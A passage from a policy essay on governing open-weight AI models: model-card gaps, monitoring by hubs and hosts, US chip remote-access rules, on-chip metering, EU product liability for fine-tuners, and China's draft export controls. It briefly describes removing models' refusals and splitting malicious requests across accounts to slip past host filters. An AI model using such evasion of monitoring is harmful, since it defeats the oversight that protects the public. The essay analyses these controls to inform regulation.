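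Hubs could require better information in model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 85 percent had an explicit licence. Only 75 percent had anything specific to safety, and 21 percent had a policy on acceptable uses.

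Even the 75 percent figure is generous, because the researchers looked for keywords from a US government list of AI risks, and a card can mention biological weapons without reporting a single test. They found that safety sections often contain only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no details of how it was tested or when its safeguards fail. A model's popularity made almost no difference to how much its card covered. The developer's habits mattered more, and Google and Meta generally used more of the keywords than Alibaba's Qwen team.

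The cards also rarely describe a model's origins in full. A developer may have distilled its model from another, or used another model to judge its behaviour. If the card leaves this out, a company that builds on the model can't tell which faults it has inherited. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would name these other models and explain how the developer trained and tested the model's behaviour. Such a card would have shown that Rakuten AI 3.0 came from DeepSeek, which people instead learned by reading its configuration files.

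A hub could check some claims about which model a new one was built from. Fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the originals, so software can compare a new model with its claimed parent. This wouldn't work for distillation, because the student model has its own weights. The hub would then have to trust the developer or ask for training records.

Many use policies also have no legal force. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards don't mention it, and most Qwen models come with a licence that lets people use them for anything. American courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to. Chae and colleagues want licences that are written for open-weight models and include the use restrictions. That would help a developer sue a business that broke the restrictions, but it wouldn't help the developer find a private user who did.

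A hub with almost three million models can't examine each one closely. It could start with the 1.5 percent that account for nearly all downloads, though that is still about 44,000 models. This would work well for improving documentation for honest deployers, but not for finding abusive models, which can do serious harm with few downloads. The celebrity models on Civitai, for example, averaged only about 430 downloads each. To deal with abusive models, a hub needs automated checks on every upload and staff who act quickly on reports.

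### What a hosting company can see

A hosting company has much better evidence of misuse than a hub, because it handles the requests. In 2023 Civitai let visitors generate images on its own site but paid OctoML to run the models, so OctoML received users' prompts and generated the images on servers it rented from Amazon. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML executives acknowledged that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML introduced new safeguards and then, days after the press reports, ended the contract, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*.

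OctoML could see the abuse and could have stopped serving it, but it acted only after reporters found out, which is an argument for a legal duty. One company's refusal also has a limited effect. Civitai was still selling image generation in May 2025, so it had evidently found another way to run the models.

Hosts already have most of the tools they would need. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling how people use AI models and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. The ratings draw on evidence from only four companies, and they measure whether the technology exists, not whether it would satisfy a regulator. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 and gave the same rating to five.

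A host can put its own filter around K3, or around a version modified to remove its refusals, without Moonshot's help. Ansari finds that controls on the host's platform can keep working after the model is fine-tuned. But they work only if the host cooperates, and none of the 20 controls is adequate against a skilled state that runs the model itself.

Customer identity checks are harder to design for hosts than for companies that rent out large clusters, because hosts receive huge numbers of small, automated requests. A check that applied only to big spenders would miss a lot of misuse. For example, at Moonshot's price for K3, writing 100,000 scam emails of 300 tokens each costs about $450. Checking everyone would catch more but would burden students and hobbyists who spend a few dollars. A host could instead filter dangerous requests by default and relax the filter for customers who prove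 they do security or biological research.

Even a host that reads every request may not understand what a customer is doing. A hacker can split an attack into harmless-looking programming tasks, spread them over several accounts, or send some to another host. If a suspicious request comes through an account that a deployer uses for many users, the host could ask the deployer to identify and block the user, but this works only if the deployer keeps records.

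### The privacy cost

Monitoring means that software, and sometimes staff as well, will read things people expected to keep private, such as medical questions, legal advice and unpublished code. Identity checks make this worse by attaching names to that material. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests is much more intrusive than monitoring a training run, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.

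Because serious misuse is rare, even a good filter flags mostly harmless requests. Suppose a host handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. A filter that catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the harmless ones would flag 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If staff reviewed every flagged request, over 99 percent of the private messages they read would be harmless.

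A legislature could limit the intrusion by requiring filters only for a few severe harms and making hosts delete unflagged requests quickly. A host could also look for patterns across several requests before a person reads any of them. These limits would let some misuse through, but a host that kept every request would attract thieves and governments that want to know what people ask.

Confidential computing, a privacy technology, would stop the host from seeing customers' data, because the chip processes it in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. Gomes counts this among the safeguards that could make open models safer, and a hospital might insist on it for patients' records. But the host could then scan the hospital's requests only if the filter also ran inside the protected area, and the hospital would have to accept that.

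Legal duties would also remove a commercial reason not to check customers' identities. When seven companies sell the same model at much the same price, one that demands a passport will lose customers to the other six. If the law requires all seven to check, none will lose business to the others for doing so, although some customers may still go to hosts abroad.

### Cloud companies and the November 2026 rule

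Cloud companies that rent out whole servers normally see less than hosts do, but they still know a good deal about their customers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that their billing systems already record the type of chips, the hours of use and the network traffic. One set of programs used such data to distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. No one has systematically tested these programs against customers trying to disguise their work.

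President Biden's revoked executive order called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The researchers Egan and Heim have proposed that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could avoid detection by dividing the work among several companies, so the companies would have to share information. This monitoring would also be much better at finding large training runs than misuse of a finished model.

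The United States now requires customer checks only to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power they aren't allowed to buy. American export controls already stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country, such as Malaysia. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals.

The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau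 or certain other countries, including Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

Suppose a data centre in Norway has 2,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a company from Shenzhen. The rented chips total about 16 million TPP, so a supplier would need a licence to send the centre additional advanced chips. If the centre rented out only 500, it would be under the threshold. Splitting the 1,000 chips between two linked sites wouldn't avoid the licence requirement, because the rule counts sites that work as one together.

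The rule also applies to chips already in place. If the Norwegian centre had no Chinese customers when it bought the chips, it would need a licence to start serving them on this scale. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that data centres already providing "significant" computing power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Work done only on systems that recommend products or content is exempt if the exporter reports it.

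To enforce this, the rule makes suppliers investigate their customers' customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter must obtain information about a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the centre can't or won't provide enough, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the missing information a little more mildly, as a warning sign the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Either way, an exporter such as Nvidia has a strong reason to refuse a data centre that keeps poor records.

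Ownership can be hard to trace, though. American agencies are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power to Chinese companies, over possible violations of export controls. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and a criminal inquiry followed. A small data centre is unlikely to establish who is behind a customer through a questionnaire when a government with subpoena powers needs years to do so.

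The Commerce Department may also have exceeded its powers. It used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale points out that the department had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The House has passed the bill, but it isn't law. It would let the department require licences for remote access itself if that access could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The November rule applies only when chips move abroad or their use changes there, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents a server in Virginia, a gap the bill could close.

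The rule limits the training of open-weight models more than their use. By Epoch AI's compute estimate, 750 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would take about seven months to train Kimi K2.5. A Chinese developer below the threshold could therefore still train a strong model, but slowly. The same chips could hold more than 20 copies of K3 and serve many customers. Because the rule depends on a customer's nationality rather than on what the customer does, it restricts a Shenzhen company that trains a weather model but not a Chicago criminal who rents a server to run K3 without its refusals. A legislature could use similar customer checks against misuse, but it would have to define what cloud companies should look for.

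### Checks built into chips

A chip could in principle report its location, count its own operations or block unapproved work. Such checks would cover buyers who own their machines, whom cloud companies can't monitor. Nvidia already has some of this technology. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia plans to require some specialised cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track the location of their chips for government audits. An industry group including Nvidia had earlier said that tracking might not be feasible.

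Knowing a chip's location helps against smuggling, but it doesn't show who is using the chip over the internet or for what, so a customer in Shenzhen can still use a chip that never leaves Malaysia.

Counting operations would provide more information, and Ansari describes three designs. The cheapest would use performance counters that the H100 already has, but they are meant for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's low-level software could tamper with them. The second puts thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip that each stop working when a licensed allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The third puts a separate processor in a sealed case to inspect everything going in and out of the AI chip. This design is easier to protect physically but might slow the chip down, and nobody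 has published measurements of how much.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Companies already keep them |
| Checks on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Remote Access Security Act | The House has passed it, but it isn't law |
| AI Overwatch Act, which includes limits on remote access | Congressional leaders have reportedly agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which hasn't passed |
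| Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or similar monitoring | Same as the AI Overwatch Act |
| Nvidia's location software | Nvidia has announced a requirement for some foreign customers |
| Tamper-resistant meters inside chips | Proposed, with no working prototype known to Ansari in April |

Gomes goes further, proposing that chips log training runs and restrict work that lacks attestation, a signed record of what the chip is running. Governments could then allow wide distribution of weights while supervising the machines that use them. Someone would have to decide what counts as approved work, however, and if chips needed permission from California or Washington, poorer countries would lose much of the independence that open weights give them. Gomes proposes an international body to manage approvals, which would require agreement between states.

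A meter would also miss the dangerous changes that require the least computing power. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active weights on 100 million tokens takes roughly five hours on eight H100s at 40 percent of their top speed. A meter set to detect training runs of 10²⁵ operations would not register it. To catch such small jobs, a scheme would have to inspect an enormous amount of ordinary work and still determine from the log whether the training had removed a safeguard or improved a customer-service tool.

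### Why older hardware matters

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these mechanisms, and another four years to spread them widely enough. If they began in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, and for some time afterwards, people could use chips without them.

Nobody can add a sealed security processor to a chip that has already left the factory. Nvidia could offer a software update that reports location or usage, but an owner who wanted to avoid supervision could refuse it or buy second-hand chips without it. A government could require cloud companies to retire old chips early, at great expense, but would have trouble finding every privately owned server.

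Old chips matter less for training frontier models, because developers need huge numbers of the fastest chips to keep up. But a chip that can run a published model today will still run it in 2034. Twenty H100s have enough memory to hold K3's weights, and a few more would provide working space. Chip-based schemes would therefore take effect much sooner against someone trying to train the next leading model than against someone misusing an existing one.

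Ansari adds that the schemes depend on a few factories making nearly all advanced chips, and that this may change before engineers finish developing the schemes. He also thinks hardware that reveals tampering is more realistic than hardware nobody can tamper with. Such hardware would suit inspectors who visit a known data centre, but it would not help with chips in a private basement that nobody inspects.

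### Models on private machines

Even if hubs, hosts and cloud companies carried out all these duties, people could still run smaller models unobserved. A model with 14 billion weights, at the upper end of the common sizes in the SentinelLABS scan, takes up about 7 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per weight, so it fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The hub may know which account downloaded the file, but it has no record of someone who got a copy from a friend, and no intermediary sees the requests users send to the model.

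How much this matters depends on the task. A host can refuse to write scam emails with K3, but a fraudster can write good ones with a small model on a laptop. Sexual deepfakes can also be made without a host, since the equipment Hawkins and colleagues describe fits under a desk. The hardest kinds of hacking still require a much larger model, which usually means using a host or renting a server.

That last group is fairly small today, but the range of tasks people can do at home grows as small models improve. If Epoch AI's 2025 finding still holds, models that run on consumer graphics cards match the general performance of the best hosted models within about a year. A duty on hosts to watch for a particular kind of misuse may therefore cover most people capable of that misuse when the law passes, but a much smaller share a year or two later.

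## Duties and liability for those who modify and deploy models

Laws against a harm still apply when no hub or host can see what someone does with a model. Lawmakers can build on this by regulating how people use AI rather than regulating the models. If a bank rejects loan applicants because of their race, a regulator can fine the bank whether it used GPT-5.5, a modified version of Qwen or a spreadsheet. The regulator doesn't need the model developer's cooperation, because the bank has to comply.

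An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) recommends that states update their general and sector-specific laws, such as data protection rules, which already cover many businesses that use AI. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, criticised the EU for focusing on general-purpose models and paying too little attention to how people deploy high-risk ones. *Regulating AI Hypothetically and in Reality*, from the American think tank AEI, goes further and calls it futile to hold developers accountable for uses they can't control. That overstates the case, since developers can still filter the training data and test a model before publishing it.

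Engler also wanted developers to give the companies that build on their models the information they need, and even the models. With an open-weight release, the bank can test its own copy as thoroughly as it likes, but it usually can't find out what was in the training data. So a law on use can apply even if the developer doesn't help, but some deployers will then struggle to comply.

### Acceptable-use licences

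Developers can set their own rules for use. An acceptable-use licence lets people download a model on condition that they don't use it for certain purposes, typically crimes such as fraud, child abuse or writing malware. Some licences also forbid certain modifications. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests that the law could require developers to prohibit dangerous changes, such as fine-tuning that weakens a model's safeguards, and to enforce the ban. Many developers, including Alibaba for most Qwen models, don't restrict how their models are used or modified.

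Normally only the developer can sue over a breach of the licence, because it is an agreement between the developer and the user. A woman who finds her face in a sexual deepfake isn't a party to that agreement. The developer has lost little or no money, so a lawsuit would mainly protect someone else, at the developer's expense. It's also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract law, and someone who got a modified copy from a friend may never have agreed to a contract.

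No well-known court case has tested an acceptable-use licence against someone who downloaded an open-weight model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma write in *Untangling AI Openness* that making the weights public severely hampers a developer's ability to enforce its terms. They also cite research showing that American courts tend to enforce mass-market software licences. A developer might therefore win against an identifiable company that clicked "accept", if the developer ever learned of the breach.

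Licences are more useful between businesses that know each other, such as Moonshot and the largest hosts of Kimi K3. Williams and colleagues note that a contract can determine whether the developer or the modifier pays for a harm. A company that ignored an explicit warning in a licence would also find it hard to convince a court that it had been careful.

### Direct duties on modifiers

A legislature could give modifiers legal duties of their own instead of leaving enforcement to developers. Williams and colleagues list six kinds of duty. A modifier might have to register with a regulator, update the model's documentation, test the modified version, replace any safeguards it had weakened, report incidents, or adopt internal safety policies.

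One objection to placing duties on modifiers is that there are too many of them to oversee. People upload roughly 200 modified versions of Qwen every day. A regulator that spent one hour on each would need 25 people working eight-hour days for that model family alone. Williams and colleagues also worry that compliance costs would drive out start-ups, and that there wouldn't be enough experts to prepare and check safety cases for so many companies. Some modifiers may not know they have weakened a safeguard, or may lack the access or information to repair it.

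Williams and colleagues therefore sketch a narrow test. It would cover a modifier only if the original model was already under regulation and at least one of two further conditions applied:

- The modifier knowingly or intentionally made a significant change to the model's safeguards.
- The modifier had some other reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer, a large gain in a dangerous ability, or heavy use of computing power.

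A modifier that met the test would have to register and explain what it had changed and why. It would also have to show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken measures to reduce it, such as confining the model to a restricted environment.

The San Francisco start-up's modification, which stopped a model refusing questions about hacking, falls far below the European Commission's one-third guideline. That wouldn't matter under the test Williams and colleagues propose, because the start-up removed the refusals on purpose. If the EU adopted the test, the start-up would have to register and would struggle to justify posting the weights for anyone to download. But California couldn't use the test against it, because the original model is below the state's compute threshold. The test closes the gap for modifications that take little compute, but it leaves any gaps in the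 rules for original models.

Registration also depends on honesty. A company that sells a modified model to hospitals would probably register, but someone who removes a model's refusals in order to commit a crime wouldn't.

Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and require original developers to plan for modification, and would introduce these duties for modifiers only if enough harm still occurred. They concede that many possible duties on original developers, such as monitoring how people fine-tune a model, are impractical for open weights. They also found surprisingly few verified cases of harm by modifiers, and suggest that this may be because it's hard to prove that a modification caused a harm. That is a problem for their plan, since a government that waits for proof could wait a long time even if the harm is real. Modified image models are an exception, because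 when an uploader names a model after a real person, there is little doubt about its purpose.

### Proving fault and causation

Someone who has suffered harm can sue, but in a negligence case they generally have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. With an open-weight model, the developer can blame the modifier, the modifier can blame the deployer, and each may hold evidence that the injured person has never seen.

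Nobel and colleagues think American law currently rewards the wrong behaviour. A developer that publishes weights "as is" can argue that it no longer controls what happens, so its decision was too remote from any injury to count as a legal cause. Publishing safety tests, however, creates a record that lawyers can use against the developer. Open-weight release, which nobody can reverse, may therefore carry the least legal risk.

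One proposal is a "duty to inquire", which would require deployers to read a model's documentation and look for known flaws, with more effort expected for riskier uses. This would suit a hospital or a bank. It would achieve less where the documentation contains only a general warning, as the safety sections of many model cards do. Official guidance could help courts decide what else counts as reasonable care, such as retesting a model after fine-tuning.

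### The EU's Product Liability Directive

In Europe, an injured person may not have to prove carelessness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, even if they took every reasonable precaution. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, including software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud.

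Under the directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as a manufacturer. National or EU safety rules may define "substantial". If they don't, a change counts as substantial only if it increases the risk or creates a new hazard, and also alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. The directive sets no compute threshold, so fine-tuning that uses little compute can qualify. But OpenAI tested what would happen if someone removed gpt-oss's refusals, so a modifier who did exactly that might argue that OpenAI had foreseen the change and that the last condition isn't met.

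Several rules make it easier for an injured person to win a case. If they present a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. When a case is too technically difficult to prove, the injured person may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Defendants can try to rebut these presumptions. They can't rely on a licence that disclaims liability to the injured person.

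The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a student uploads a model as a hobby and a company builds it into a product, the company is liable for defects in the model and the student isn't. The position is less clear for Alibaba, which gives away Qwen's weights and sells cloud services. The recitals in the pre-adoption text, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), support either reading. Posting free software on an open repository doesn't normally count as putting it on the market, but supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial, for instance as part of a sponsorship campaign. According to Kociok's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026), Germany's draft law limits the exemption to genuinely non-commercial software and treats software offered in exchange for personal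 data as commercial.

The directive also gives more protection to companies that have given up control of their products. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It can't use this defence for a software defect if it still controls the software, and being able to supply updates counts as control. Courts will have to decide whether an open-weight developer has this kind of control, since it can publish an update but can't install it for anyone.

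Each member state must pass its own law to apply the directive. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June 2026. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older models normally stay under the previous rules, but Jones Day notes that a substantial modification after the deadline may bring a product under the new ones. The Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026), so national law still governs negligence claims.

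Britain may follow the EU in treating software and AI as products. Its Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is consulting on the change until January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### Proposals in the United States

American proposals concentrate on developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. The duty of care that Senate negotiators have proposed also targets those risks.

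How much the House bill would help with open-weight models depends on whether it counts someone who fine-tunes a model as a developer. If it doesn't, an injured person might find it easier to sue a laboratory in China than the American start-up that removed the model's safeguards. The European directive avoids this problem by explicitly including those who modify models. It may also be easier to apply to publishers of weights, because in the United States they could argue that the First Amendment protects publication as speech. Nobel and colleagues consider it an open question whether it does.

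### A worked example

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model in January 2027. A Polish start-up fine-tunes it to be an encouraging fitness coach and sells the result to a Dutch company, which uses it to control a home treadmill. A French hosting company runs the model. One customer tells the coach that she feels dizzy. It urges her to keep going and raises the speed, and she falls and breaks her wrist. Her treatment and lost wages come to €40,000.

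| Company | Under the EU directive | Under negligence law |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch treadmill company | Liable as the manufacturer, even if the fault was in a component it bought | Liable if reasonable testing would have included users who felt ill |
| Polish start-up | Liable if its modified model was defective | Liable if it should have tested the model again after fine-tuning |
| French host | Probably not liable if its service worked properly | Probably not liable unless it knew of the danger |
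| Chinese developer | Liable only if it supplied the model commercially and the model was already defective | Liable only if releasing the model in that state was careless and helped cause the fall |

An expert could find out where the fault arose by replaying the conversation 1,000 times with each version of the model. Suppose the original model raises the speed 10 times and the fine-tuned one 300 times. The fine-tuning then accounts for about 290 of those 300 failures, or 97 percent, which is strong evidence against the start-up. If the original had failed 200 times, the figure would be only a third. A court that required the fine-tuning to be the more likely cause might then reject a negligence claim against the start-up, even though the fine-tuning had made the model more dangerous. Open weights make this test easier to run because anyone can keep an exact copy of both versions, whereas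 the operator of a hosted model may have changed or retired it by the time of the trial.

Under the directive, the customer can claim the full €40,000 from any company that is liable, without waiting for the companies to settle this. She would probably choose the treadmill company, which could then try to recover some of the money from the start-up. If the start-up has gone bankrupt, the treadmill company bears the loss.

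This gives the treadmill company a reason to be careful. If it expects five such accidents, they will cost it €200,000. A €30,000 test that prevents four of them saves €160,000, so the company should pay for the test even if no regulator asks it to.

### An anonymous deployer with no assets

Now suppose an anonymous man fine-tunes the model himself and offers it as a free fitness coach on a messaging app. A user follows its advice and suffers the same injury. The directive doesn't cover him because he isn't acting commercially, so she has to find him and then sue him for negligence.

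His expected payment is at most his chance of losing in court multiplied by the damage or his assets, whichever is smaller. If he has no assets, it is zero. If he has €1,000 and a 5 percent chance of losing, it is €50, and because he can't pay more than he has, it is the same for €40,000 of damage as for €40 million. A €500 test that would certainly have prevented a €40,000 injury is well worth it for society, but it would save him at most €50.

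Criminal law can punish people who have no money, but the police still have to identify them. Gomes finds that liability gives commercial actors an incentive to behave well but doesn't address non-commercial misuse. The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims who have nobody to sue. Such a scheme could pay for the user's treatment, but it wouldn't make the man more careful.

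A legislature could make the original developer pay instead, because the developer has money and chose to publish the weights. This might persuade a large company to test its models more thoroughly. But Nobel and colleagues warn that broad liability could destroy volunteer projects, which can't afford lawsuits, and leave the market to the biggest firms. A small laboratory couldn't pay for the damage from a major disaster, and a foreign one might ignore a court judgment.

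### Ordinary and catastrophic harms

Laws on use are enough for many accidents at established businesses, such as the treadmill company. These businesses can pay and want to keep their customers, and each case teaches other companies what to avoid. But such accidents don't show that these laws are enough for all ordinary harms, or that they come too late for catastrophic ones.

But many ordinary harms have anonymous perpetrators. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake at home may be as hard to find as the fitness coach, and compensation can't undo the victim's humiliation. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy also don't by themselves give anyone a claim under the directive. A business can't use it to recover the cost of a hacking attack, because only individuals can claim.

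A firm with €50 million in assets that caused €10 billion of damage could compensate for only 0.5 percent of it, and no payment would bring back anyone who died. But laws on use can also apply before anyone is hurt. Williams and colleagues point to a British bill that would make it an offence to possess AI models optimised for creating child sexual abuse material, so the police could act before anyone uses one. They also describe aviation rules under which a company that modifies an aircraft must prove that the change is safe before the aircraft can fly.

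Under the aviation approach, a regulator could require an electricity company to test an AI agent before letting it control part of the grid, whoever had trained or modified the model. This could prevent a catastrophic accident, because the company would need permission to connect the agent. It wouldn't stop someone from planning an attack with a private copy of the same model, because they wouldn't ask for permission.

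## Export controls, bans and agreements between states

A country that makes its own developers test or withhold their models is still exposed to models published elsewhere. Suppose the best open-weight model from China scores 60 on a test of hacking skill, the best from the United States scores 52, and the best from Europe scores 45. Criminals can download any of them, so only the highest score matters. If only the US government blocks its country's model, criminals can still get the one that scores 60, whereas if only the Chinese government does so, the best they can get scores 52. The best available score falls to 45 only if both governments act.

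The strongest open models are now mostly Chinese. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that Chinese laboratories provide nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models. An American or European release rule therefore does little to prevent deliberate misuse if no Chinese developer obeys it, while a Chinese rule could do a lot. The Chinese government can control what its companies publish, other governments can try to keep Chinese models out, or they can all agree on common limits.

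### China's draft of 16 October 2026

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) translates a version whose newest entries were about making lithium-ion batteries. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, recent additions have mostly been technologies in which China dominates world production.

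In the summer of 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met leading AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. On 16 October that ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies subject to export bans or restrictions. Under the draft, companies could not export six of the AI technologies and would need a licence to export the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm JT&N.

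The most important entry for open weights covers the core technology of large models, including the weights, key versions saved during training, source code, architecture designs, and methods for making training and use more efficient. An exporter would need a licence if the model met any of three criteria.

| Criterion | Chinese models it covered in October 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | None, on outside estimates | Too high for any Chinese model so far |
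| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 | A developer can choose a slightly smaller design |
| Among the world's top ten in public evaluations | Depends on whose ranking counts | Rank isn't the same as danger |

The compute criterion uses the same figure as California's SB 53. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used only about a fifth of that amount of compute.

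The size criterion covers more models. K3 probably falls outside the American state laws because it uses few of its weights for each token, but the Chinese draft counts all of them. For this reason, ChinaTalk considers total size a much better guide to the strongest Chinese models. A developer could still avoid the licence by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but for now developers are moving towards larger models. Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

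The top-ten criterion is the vaguest. The draft mentions overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, among other things, but doesn't specify which rankings count. With one ranking for each of those five qualities, up to 50 models could qualify, although some would appear on several lists and many would be American. A cheap, popular model might qualify through its usage alone. Because the criterion depends on a model's rank when the company exports it, it would keep up with the frontier, unlike a threshold set at a fixed number of operations. But a developer starting a training run couldn't know whether the resulting model would need a licence.

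Reports disagree about how widely these criteria apply. The Straits Times describes the draft as restricting models that are trained on "important data" and also meet the size or ranking criterion. On that reading, K3 would need a licence only if Moonshot had trained it on important data. China's internet regulator defines such data broadly, as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

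The Bloomberg reading is probably wrong. JT&N and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) both treat training on important data as a separate reason for needing a licence. JT&N adds that the draft's exceptions for models trained on important data don't release a model from the criteria for core technology. The draft would hardly need that limit if it contained a single combined test. The ministry's explanation, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), also doesn't confine the controls to models trained on important data. A model with more than 2 trillion parameters would therefore meet the criteria whatever its developer trained it on.

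A much smaller model could need a licence if it was trained on "important data". The draft exempts a model if that data is lawfully available to the public. It also exempts a model if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data and the developer meets further conditions, including that the model doesn't reproduce the important data in its answers. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 0.1 percent would be 15 billion tokens, if regulators measured the share in tokens. The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category.

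### Why publishing would be easier than selling

The ministry treats a transfer as an export if it moves restricted technology from China to another country. The same large model could therefore face very different rules depending on how foreigners access it.

| How foreigners use a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They send requests to the Chinese company's app, website or API | Outside the controls |
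| They use a lightweight version on their own devices | Outside the controls |
| The Chinese company runs the model on its own cloud abroad | An export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| A foreign customer receives unpublished weights | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| The Chinese company releases a new model as open source | An export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| They download a model that is already public | Outside the controls |

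An automatic licence would involve little delay. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, 谢 and 黄 (2026) quote the ministry as saying that companies could export more or less as soon as they had reported.

A Chinese company that wanted to give an unpublished model the size of K3 to a single German bank would need an ordinary licence. If it published the same weights for everyone, including criminals, it could get an automatic one. This is backwards as protection against misuse. It makes more sense as a way to protect trade secrets and keep valuable technology under Chinese control, since a company that publishes its weights has already decided to give them away. ChinaTalk also interprets the controls on large models mainly as protection for intellectual property.

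Other entries are aimed at misuse. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for writing malicious code and evading detection if the technology met certain thresholds and could be used against critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. If technology for finding software vulnerabilities exceeded certain benchmarks, it would be restricted, and exporting it would require a licence. Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies, so a company couldn't use one to publish banned technology. But if Z.ai trained a successor to GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, it might get an automatic licence to publish the weights. The ministry does not say in its explanation that a more dangerous open model would face a slower review.

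The exclusion for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish quickly. ChinaTalk points out that a company with a model above the thresholds can avoid the question of whether it needs a licence by releasing the model before the final rules take effect. But the exclusion covers only what the company has published. Moonshot has published K3's weights, but its private training code would still need a licence if it met the criteria.

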